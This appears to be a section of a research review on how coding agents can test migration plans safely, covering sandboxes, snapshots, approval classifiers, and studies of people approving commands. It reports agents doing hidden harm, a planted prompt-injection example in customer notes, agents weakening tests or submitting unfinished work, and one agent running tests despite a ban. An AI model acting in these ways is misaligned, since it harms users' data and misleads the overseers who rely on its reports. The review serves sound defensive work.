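*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 716 tasks in which an agent gets a reasonable request in a realistic project. The agent may do harm by following planted instructions, overlooking a warning in the project, or choosing a harmful method on its own, such as resetting a whole database when a targeted migration would do. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the changes they leave behind, and a language model looks for harms that the rules miss. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

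They built a second set of tasks in which neither the request nor the command reveals the harm. In each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request never mentions. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin that differs only in the tool's code, so blocking the twin's command counts as a false block.

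| Approval | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, because only the approval method differs between them. The gap on hidden harm is far too large to be chance. The gap on SABER is less certain, because the team ran each task once and the two rows' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The results also don't measure auto mode as most people use it, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

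Wu and colleagues changed SABER's scoring after finding that it counted some harmless actions as harmful, such as writing a script without running it. CAPER also had the lowest harmful rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% with auto mode and 22.9% without approval, so the change doesn't explain its advantage.

CAPER's low rate of false blocks deserves more caution because it comes from very small projects and counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. On SABER, CAPER blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks. Many of those blocks were surely right, but SABER has no harmless twins to show how many were wrong. Compared with running without any approval, CAPER lowered safe completions from 57.4% to 48.6% of tasks and raised safe refusals from 9.1% to 19.1%. On a large project, a developer should probably expect noticeably more than one false block in a hundred.

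Hu and colleagues report much higher rates of harm on SABER than the table shows. Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of the 13 models they tested in the first half of 2026, had a rate of 54.7%. They leave out runs in which the agent failed to do the task or refused without good reason, whereas Wu and colleagues count every run with a final verdict. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which both teams tested without approval, the rate is 79.6% by Hu and colleagues' method and 52.7% by Wu and colleagues' method.

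CAPER adds little time or expense on projects of this size. The snapshot, tracing and clean-up add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without an effects report. A SABER task costs 1.9 cents in model fees, compared with 0.6 cents without approval, and nearly all of the difference comes from having an approver at all.

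### Predicted and observed effects

A model might get the same information by reading the project's scripts and predicting what they will do. Wu and colleagues tested this on the hidden-harm tasks. Their predictor read the command and the working directory, and followed references between files up to three levels deep. It could not read compiled programs.

| What the approver saw | Harmful outcomes | Harmless twins blocked |
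|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented about as much harm as observation, since the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But it did nothing to reduce false blocks. The approver with predictions blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program and 46% of those whose tool was a single readable script, so code that the predictor couldn't read explains only some of the false blocks. Wu and colleagues think that the approver tends to refuse because a prediction leaves it unsure.

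This is the study's most useful result for a planning agent. A sandbox with copied data already prevents most of the harm, but every false block leaves another assumption in the plan untested.

How well observation works depends on the approver who reads the report. When the team used a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model apparently saw evidence of the damage and accepted it. The results also depend on how detailed the report is. When the report left out the changed lines, harm under the stronger approver rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, all of it from overwritten files, which then appeared only as files whose size had changed.

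### Letting the agent review its own changes

CAPER gives the evidence to a separate approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that gives the evidence to the agent first and to the user at the end. YoloFS holds the agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the real files as they were until the user commits the changes. The agent cannot commit them itself. After each command, the agent sees which files it created, changed or deleted, and it can go back to an earlier snapshot.

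The team gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden side effects and did not tell it to look for damage. It noticed and undid the harm in eight. In one of these, it found that a code checker had deleted two files, judged this unusual for such a tool, and undid the deletion. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. For example, when a deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent noticed but assumed this was a normal part of deployment. The user could still reject the changes in all three cases because they were only staged.

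Wu and colleagues had less success with this approach on their own tasks, where they gave GLM-5.3-Flash the same kind of summaries. The agent went back at least once in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. The harm remained in 33 of the 36 runs where it never went back. Overall, 35.3% of runs ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for CAPER. They conclude that something outside the agent should judge the result before the harness keeps it.

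The comparison leaves out two of YoloFS's protections. The team scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them, and their version blocked nothing, whereas the real YoloFS asks the user before a command opens sensitive files. The result is therefore convincing as a test of how well one agent checks its own work, but it provides little evidence of how safe YoloFS is with an attentive user. It fits OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer, which is that the main agent is trying to finish its task.

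Even so, a planning harness should show the agent a summary of its changes, which is easy to produce and lets the agent correct a mistake without waiting for anyone. Hu and colleagues found that in 9% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs, the model stopped for safety reasons only after doing the damage. With a snapshot, it could often have undone that damage.

### Effects that a rollback cannot reverse

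A rollback restores only what the snapshot covers. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harms were permanent, mostly because nobody had backed up or committed the work. Snapshots would have saved many of those files, but they would not have helped with leaked passwords, because a rollback can't take back a password someone has already received. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

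The same applies to a sent email, a payment or a change in someone else's system. Patil and colleagues suggest limiting the possible damage in such cases by giving the agent only the access it needs, such as permission to read emails but not to send them. CAPER turns off the network and records the attempted connections. Wu and colleagues note that a harness could also route traffic through a proxy that returns placeholder answers. The planner would still learn little from a test that needs a real answer from a payment provider.

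Some services can preview a change without making it. Patil and colleagues point to the "dry-run" options in Amazon's cloud services and in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and they would like other providers to offer the same for agents. A planner could use such a preview for systems that a snapshot doesn't cover, but it would depend on the service to describe the change correctly.

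Even inside the container, a script may behave differently from one run to the next, depending on the date, random numbers or the machine, and malicious code can detect a sandbox and wait until it runs outside one. CAPER partly protects an agent carrying out a task, because the agent keeps the state that the approver examined. A planner doesn't have this protection, because somebody will later run the same steps on the original project.

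An attacker could also spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to CAPER. They recommend using it with a sandbox, and adding human review when the stakes are high.

### Branches for comparing several options

When snapshots use few resources, an agent can start several attempts from the same point and compare them. Each attempt gets its own branch, an isolated copy that shares unchanged data with the original. Agents already seem to work this way when they can. At the database company Neon, agents created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast snapshot system for agents, explains that methods such as best-of-N need this ability. In best-of-N, an agent makes several independent attempts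 from one starting state and keeps the best one.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes branches that each hold a view of the files and a group of running programs. The parent state becomes read-only while the branches run. The first branch to succeed can commit its changes, and the system invalidates the others. This suits an agent for which any working fix will do, but a planner would do better to let every branch finish, because the developer may prefer an option that took longer.

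Their file system, BranchFS, creates a branch in under 350 microseconds, however large the project is, but working in the branch can be slow. When Zhong and colleagues tried BranchFS on the Linux kernel, it added more than two minutes to a 20-second build, and a bug stopped it from going any further.

Databases have a similar trade-off. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database. It makes one branch to add a column and a second to fill it in. Tests show nearly every customer in the lowest tier, so the agent returns to the first branch and tries different thresholds. The paper reports results for five workloads of this general kind on several database systems, none of which completed all five. Creating a branch took about 25 times as long on Neon as on Dolt, a database with Git-like branches. On Dolt, reads became between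 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Some of these workloads create hundreds of branches, though, and a planner comparing two or three migrations would hardly notice either problem.

It matters more that a branch includes everything the experiment uses. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, give the example of a Python program connected to a database. If a harness branches only the database, the program keeps outdated information about the tables. If it branches only the program, trial updates in one branch show up in the others. They recommend saving the whole environment when no narrower method is safe. In early results they report, one tool saved 1 GB of files and memory in about 1.5 seconds, while an existing container tool took nearly nine.

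### A planner that keeps only the report

CAPER keeps the result of an allowed command because its agent is doing the actual work, whereas a planning agent has no changes worth keeping. A planning agent's harness could run each experiment in a branch, return the output and the effects report, and always discard the branch. The project would stay unchanged, and nobody would have to decide whether a modified file was a harmless cache or source code, a distinction Codex's planning rules rely on.

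The approver would also no longer have to judge whether the changes were acceptable, only whether the output was safe to return and whether the command needed anything outside the branch. Damage inside the branch would become a finding for the planner to use. CAPER withholds the output of a blocked command and gives only a reason, but a planner should get the full list of what the command destroyed, because the plan has to prevent that damage.

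It makes more sense for the harness to discard the branch once the agent has answered a question. It can't do so after every command, because the tests need the library that an earlier command installed. Claude Code's own saved copies can't replace the branch because, as Wang and Zheng point out, they miss changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`. Discarding a branch also doesn't protect secrets that the agent has already read, so the sandbox's limits on file and network access have to stay.

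No test of CAPER or YoloFS involved a planning agent, so their benefit for planning is still a guess. Wu and colleagues do describe a case close to the shop's problem. A user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but CAPER's approver blocked it after detecting that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

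The shop's database server and the copied orders would have to be inside the container. Otherwise, a rollback would restore the files but leave the database rows changed. The developer should also have the harness stop the server before each snapshot, because CAPER's rollback restores files but not running programs.

The agent could start by running `make test` with the project's original settings file but without the live password. Without network access, the command couldn't reach the live database, but the effects report would show the address it tried. The developer would learn that the tests point at live data before anyone ran them for real. The agent could then switch to the copied orders and run the tests with version 2.

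The effects report would be less helpful with `migrate.py`. Losing 312 of 40,000 orders removes less than 1% of the rows, and the new date format changes the file size anyway, so the loss might not show in the report. To detect it, the agent has to count the rows before and after the migration. The report reveals unexpected changes to files, but someone has to think to check whether the right rows survived.

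Once the agent knows about the 312 dates, it can make two branches from the same snapshot. In one, it extends the script to read those dates, and in the other, it corrects the dates and runs the original script. It counts the rows in both, checks whether any other orders changed, and puts both results in the plan before the harness discards the branches. The live migration will run on a database that has gained orders since the snapshot, so the plan should include a backup and another row count.

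## What experiments add to a plan, and how far their results can be trusted

Copies, sandboxes and snapshots can make an experiment fairly safe, but somebody has to set them up, and every run takes time and tokens. The effort is worthwhile only if the result leads to a better plan. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested directly whether experiments improve plans, by having the same agent plan the same changes with and without trial runs. The closest studies compare agents fixing bugs with and without permission to run code, plans written at different points in an investigation, and ways of searching through several attempts.

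### When a result can change the plan

An experiment is useless for planning if the developer would choose the same plan whatever the result was. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves more generally that a planner gains from an observation only if it comes before an irreversible outcome and changes the best next step.

The proof sorts the possible futures into two groups that the planner can tell apart after looking. Let S₁(c) and S₂(c) be the total cost of continuing with plan c in each group. If the planner must choose before looking, its lowest total cost is the minimum of S₁(c) + S₂(c). If it can look first, it picks the best plan for each group, and the total is min S₁(c) + min S₂(c), which is never higher. The two totals are equal if the same plan is best for both groups.

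Suppose the shop's `migrate.py` has a 90% chance of being able to read every date. If it can't read some of them, running it unchanged leads to a ten-hour repair. Extending the script in advance takes two hours and prevents this. Without a trial, the better choice is to run the script unchanged, which adds one hour of work on average. With a trial, the agent extends the script only when necessary, and the average falls to 0.2 hours. The trial therefore saves 48 minutes on average, which may be less than the time needed to set it up. If the repair would take 100 hours, the better choice without a trial is to extend the script, and a trial saves 1.8 hours on average.

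### Agents with and without the ability to run code

In the closest controlled comparison, *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and varied how much code the agents could run. In the strictest mode, the prompt forbade tests and project scripts, and the team left the projects' dependencies uninstalled.

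| Agent and model | Bugs fixed without running code | Bugs fixed with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0% | 10.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the ban, so the team reran it on 100 of the bugs with test commands blocked. It fixed 63 instead of 67. Without running code, it used less than half as many tokens and finished in about half the time.

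The runs most relevant to planning are those an agent makes before its first edit. Claude Code made such runs on 55% of the bugs it fixed in both modes. Just under half of these runs pointed it towards the faulty code, for example with a file name or line number. It edited the right file over 95% of the time in both modes, so it could apparently find most of these bugs by reading.

These results are a good reason not to run tests out of habit, but they don't show that experiments are useless. With 100 bugs from each of two versions of the benchmark, the study could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the bugs are public, so some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data. The shop's questions are also different, because a bug's cause is usually in the source code, where an agent can read it, while the number of unreadable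 dates depends on 40,000 rows outside it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* when they encouraged agents to write new test files or discouraged them from doing so. For each of four models, the number of issues fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500. The agents could run code in both conditions, so the result is evidence about writing extra tests, not about running code in general.

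More recent models can still benefit a lot from outside evidence, at least when the right answer is to do nothing. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code unnecessarily in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. When a separate checking program reported no problems, both models left the code alone every time. Five changes are a small sample, and the request to fix something probably encouraged the edits. But developers make the same kind of request when they ask an agent to plan a migration that may need no code changes.

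### Plans written before and after an investigation

Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, tested delaying the plan until an agent has investigated the bug. The agent starts by reading files and running commands. When it first tries to edit the source code, the harness blocks the edit, and a separate model reads the record so far and writes a plan. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs, this raised the share of bugs the agent fixed from 50.2% to 65.0%.

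Much of the gain probably came from the planner, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far stronger than the agent's own model, Qwen3-coder. When the team resumed 223 failed runs from a point before the first edit, 79 succeeded with plans by GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 12 succeeded with plans by Qwen3-coder, hardly more than the nine that succeeded with no plan.

The team also varied when the plan was written. Plans based on only the first 20% of the agent's actions rescued 43 of 161 failed runs, compared with 56 for plans written shortly before the first edit. This difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the later planner had seen both more source code and more test results, and the study can't separate their effects. Other controlled experiments on planning, such as those in *DCAS* (2026), vary which model writes the plan rather than what the planner has been able to run.

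In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' instructions instead. They analysed 21,120 runs in which agents using four models received different versions of a standard procedure: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. Removing the instruction to reproduce the bug lowered success for all four models. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, much of the drop came from badly formatted tool calls, which have little to do with the value of experiments.

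But an experiment can make a plan worse if it tests the wrong thing. The agent fixed some bugs only when it skipped the reproduction test, because the test it had otherwise written was wrong and it wasted effort trying to make that test pass. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to run the existing tests at the start also hurt its performance, apparently because setup problems and irrelevant output distracted it.

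Reading a plan is a poor substitute for testing it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared judgements of plan quality with task success and found a correlation of at most 0.181. Those tasks did not resemble software migrations, but the result is a reason not to approve a plan just because it looks thorough.

### Experiments on library upgrades

The evidence closest to the shop's problem comes from upgrades that change how a library behaves without changing how programs call it. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat plugin that used a library function, `sample`, to get three random items. After the upgrade, the function returned one item regardless of the number requested. Six tests failed, but the error messages named only the test file, not the library.

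Their tool, BBCFixer, finds the cause with an experiment before the agent begins its repair:

1. It runs the failing test with the old library version and then with the new one, recording every call into the library and the value returned.
2. It looks for calls whose return values differ and ranks them, with calls from the project's own code first.
3. It takes the highest-ranked call and searches the library's changes for related lines. This matters because the changes between versions had a median length of 115,866 lines, far too much for an agent to read.
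4. It gives the agent the differing call and the relevant lines.

On 100 such upgrades, BBCFixer raised the average pass rate by up to 17% compared with an agent that got no such evidence, and it needed up to 27% fewer steps per successful repair. That agent could presumably run tests too, so the gain seems to come from a well-chosen comparison and the library changes it revealed, rather than from just running code. The same method would suit the shop. If a call returned `2026-08-11` under version 1 and `11/08/2026` under version 2, the difference would immediately explain a date failure.

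An agent that runs tests without such a method can still fail. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and model on 203 real upgrades and checked the results with hidden tests. Claude Code with Gemini 3.5 Flash ran tests or builds in 197 of the upgrades but completed only 57. The best combination, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, ran them in 169 and completed 100. In *DepRepair* (2026), which used a different set of 95 broken upgrades, a direct call to GPT-5.5 repaired 78 and the Codex agent repaired 83. That small gap also reflects the agent's other abilities, so it doesn't clearly measure how much running code helps.

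### Searching several branches

Trying several approaches helps when a program can score the results. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) tested this with agents working on open-ended research problems. At intervals, the system makes several copies of the agent's workspace, has the agent continue in each one with an empty conversation, and keeps the copy with the highest score. Over 11 tasks, the average normalised score was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 with only the conversation cleared, 0.57 with only the copies, and 0.71 with both. Clearing the conversation seems to help the agent abandon an idea that isn't working.

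Fu and colleagues describe coding systems that work similarly, using test results to decide which attempt to continue. For the shop, the number of correctly converted orders would be a sensible score. But the highest-scoring branch might fill in the 312 unreadable dates with guesses, when the developer would rather correct them by hand. A planner should therefore use the scores to drop branches that fail and let the developer choose among the rest.

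### What a passing test proves

A passing test shows that the code did what the test checked, in the environment where it ran. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that the commercial agents failed to fix even though they had tested their fixes. At least one of the agent's own test runs had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex.

The project's existing tests may not cover the change either. *MigrateLib* (2025), which replaces one Python library with another, needed past migrations whose tests could check its work. Of the 46 migrations whose tests ran successfully, only 25 had tests that covered the migrated code. Before relying on passing tests, the shop's agent should check that they run the code that reads and writes dates.

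A failure on an accurate copy is often more informative than a pass. If the script can't read 312 dates in the copy, it can't read them in the live database either. But some failures come from the sandbox itself. Lin and colleagues found that when the commercial agents ran tests after an edit, 15–34% of the runs failed because of missing packages and similar problems.

The sandbox can also differ from the real system in ways that hide a fault. In the shop, there are four differences to consider.

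The developer replaced customers' names and addresses with invented ones, which are probably tidier than the originals. If version 2 handles accented letters differently, tests on a copy with only unaccented names won't reveal the difference.

A stand-in for the payment provider may accept any request. If the shop starts sending order dates in a new format, the real provider might reject them even though every test against the stand-in passed.

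**Load.** Nobody places orders in the test database, so a test there may not show what happens when customers are ordering while the script runs. On the live database, the script might lock the orders table and stop customers from buying anything for twenty minutes. It might also list all the orders at the start and convert them one by one, so an order that arrives during the conversion would keep its old date format. Counting rows would not catch this, because the order's row would still be there.

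Speed measurements from a sandbox deserve similar caution. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran performance fixes that coding agents had submitted to real projects. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted, 18 delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant benefit or made the code slower.

The sandbox may install version 2.0.3 of a library on Monday and the live system 2.0.4 on Thursday, and other packages can change too. Buffer, which makes software for scheduling social media posts, had an outage after it updated a dependency for a single service. The update rewrote a lock file (a list of exact package versions) that other parts of the system shared, and the new versions broke the website's interface. The simplest protection is to save the lock file from the experiment and use it for the real migration. For larger migrations,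 *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026) proposes a separate agent that builds a reproducible environment and updates it as the migration proceeds.

Even careful checks can miss problems that appear after deployment. According to Luo and colleagues, Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed after deployment.

An agent can learn more from a sandbox by varying the conditions. *SafeCommit* (2026) proposes that an agent act only if the action is safe in every one of a set of plausible situations, and otherwise gather evidence about the situations in which it would be unsafe. The shop's agent could run the migration on a copy that no other program is changing, on a copwhere another program keeps adding orders, and with each library version that the live system might install. Safety is guaranteed only for the situations that someone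 thought to include in the set.

### A sample that passes and a database that fails

Copying all 40,000 orders may be slow or require permission, so a developer might give the agent a sample of the 1,000 most recent orders. `migrate.py` converts them all, the row counts match and the tests pass. But if all 312 unreadable dates came from an ordering system that the shop replaced years ago, the sample contains none of them, and the live migration skips all 312.

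A random sample is better, but its size matters. The unreadable dates make up 0.78% of the orders.

| Orders in a random sample | Chance that it contains no unreadable date |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

The agent doesn't know the true number, so it has to estimate it from the sample. A common rule of thumb is that if a random sample of n items contains no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/n, with about 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean orders, there could still be up to about 120 unreadable ones among the 40,000. That would be acceptable if the script stopped at the first bad date, but not if it silently dropped the order.

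Here a read-only query can count the date formats in all the orders, and the agent can add examples of each unusual format to the sample. If the query needs access to live data, the developer can run it and give the agent only the counts. The plan should state how the developer chose the sample, because "1,000 orders migrated successfully" means something very different for recent orders than for random ones.

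### Planted instructions in the results

An experiment's output may also include text written by somebody else. Suppose each order has a delivery note typed in by the customer, and the developer forgot to replace these notes. `migrate.py` prints every order it can't convert, including the note. One customer has written that installing a package called `orders-date-fix` will fix the dates. The experiment subagent reads this as part of the output and recommends the package in its report.

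Nothing harmful happens during planning, because the sandbox can't reach the live database and the planner can't edit anything. But installing the package may end up in the plan as an ordinary-looking step. Once the developer approves the plan, the agent installs the package with much wider permissions than the experiment had. The planner should therefore treat the report as untrusted, even though it comes from another agent on the same side.

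A more thorough defence is to decide on the steps before reading any untrusted text. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does this with two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out code step by step:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a small program that calls the necessary tools. It never sees what the tools return.
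2. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must return data in a specified form, such as a number or a date.
3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies. It can stop a value taken from a private file from going into an email to a stranger, for example.

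For the shop, the privileged model might write a program that runs the tests with each version, migrates the copy, and reports how many tests failed and how many rows remain. A line planted in the output could still make the quarantined model return the wrong number. But it couldn't add a package to the program or send the orders anywhere, because the steps were already fixed.

This protection makes the agent less capable. On AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies.

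The bigger problem for planning experiments is that an investigation rarely has fixed steps. After learning that 312 dates are unreadable, the agent needs to see some of them to work out a repair. The privileged model can't do that if it may receive only a number, but letting it read the delivery notes removes the protection. As with Progent, the sandbox is still needed to limit what `make test` does.

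A practical compromise is to give the planner results, wherever possible, in a narrow form such as row counts, exit codes or library versions, which can't contain instructions. For the unreadable dates, the harness could return only the date field, limited to twenty characters. If the planner needs longer text, such as an error message, the developer should check any new package, web address or command that then appears in the plan.

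### Raw evidence to send with a summary

A subagent's summary can mislead even without an attack. The subagent may report that all tests passed when the runner skipped 40 of them, or it may have changed a test to make it pass. Luo and colleagues found that agents had weakened or bypassed tests in 71 of 1,262 failed upgrades. Agents also submit unfinished work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes trials in which one model submitted its work every time, but an independent check accepted only 44% of it.

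The subagent's report already has to list its commands and results. For the claims that matter most, the developer also needs the underlying files:

| Claim in the summary | Evidence to attach | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass with version 2 | The test runner's own result files for both versions | Skipped tests, or tests that never started |
| The tests are unchanged | A comparison of the test and settings files with the original commit | Deleted checks or a different database address |
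| The migration kept every order | The counting queries, their output and the identifiers of any missing orders | A count of the wrong table, or of only a sample |
| The new version works | The lock file and the database server's version | Versions that differ from those on the live system |
| The migration takes four minutes | The time of every run and a description of the load | A single lucky run on an idle machine |

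Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checking program and the environment in which the check ran. Otherwise, a genuine pass from an earlier attempt can appear beside code that has since changed.

These files mainly guard against mistakes and omissions by the model that wrote the summary. A hostile package running in the same sandbox could forge the test results or change what a counting query prints. For the most important number, the harness should stop the experiment's programs and count the rows itself, using its own connection to the test database.

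The harness could also require such evidence before the agent presents its plan. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes ECLoop, which does this for other decisions. When an agent proposes an action that commits it to something, ECLoop checks whether the agent has observed the evidence that action requires. If not, it postpones the action and tells the agent what is missing, up to three times for the same target. In the shop, a request to approve the migration could require a row count from the full copy. If the agent had tested only 1,000 recent orders, the harness would postpone the request and tell the agent to count the rest.

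## How often people and classifiers catch dangerous commands

A planning agent that experiments on copies inside a sandbox can do little damage, but many developers don't have such a setup and rely on a person or classifier to refuse dangerous commands. Published estimates of how often these approvers refuse them range from under 10% to about 90%, mostly because the studies differ in what they count as dangerous and how much the approver can see.

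### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the most direct comparison of people and a classifier in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

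The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
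| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught fewer, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

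Who makes the final decision matters much more. If the harness had passed every blocked command to the tester and accepted the tester's answer, it would have stopped 137 dangerous commands instead of 937. Claude Code does something similar when it returns to asking the user after repeated refusals. Users may well read those prompts more carefully than routine ones, but the study didn't test this.

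People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. In Claude Code, reading a project rarely triggers prompts, so a short planning session may never reach 50. A long experiment could reach 50 if the developer has to approve each command.

The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because the code wasn't theirs. A developer who recognises the name of their own live database might stop at a command a tester would approve. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so the study could also overstate how well people do in ordinary work.

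Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. The study also used commands whose text showed the danger, so its results don't apply to a command like the shop's `make test`, where the Makefile would hide a database wipe.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was measuring its own product, and it promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. Still, a modest bias in the choice of commands couldn't explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89.0%. I trust the ranking for visible dangers much more than either percentage.

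### Where people pay attention

The tester study shows that people approve most commands, even dangerous ones. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. These figures are weaker evidence because most prompts are harmless.

Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file damage and found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files, with a few reports involving both.

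Developers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention because they have to approve too many requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

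People who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. This difference could easily be due to chance.

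Knowing about the risks didn't make respondents more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but a gap remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the results suggest that warning people about dangerous commands won't be enough.

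The same survey helps explain why people reject so many plans. When respondents stepped in to correct an agent, 65% said they did so because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Developers may reject a plan simply because they don't want it, so the 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that people find dangers in plans.

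It is still a good reason to put experiment results in the plan. A developer who would approve `python migrate.py` without reading it may well stop at a line saying that 312 orders have unreadable dates, because they have to decide how the shop should handle those orders. People can probably help most by making such decisions and setting limits before the agent starts, rather than by reviewing dozens of individual commands.

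Attention to plans could fade too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They commented on specific lines of code 22% less often in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify some of the change. But a developer who has to approve ten plans a day may eventually give them as little attention as permission prompts.

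### Flagged sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

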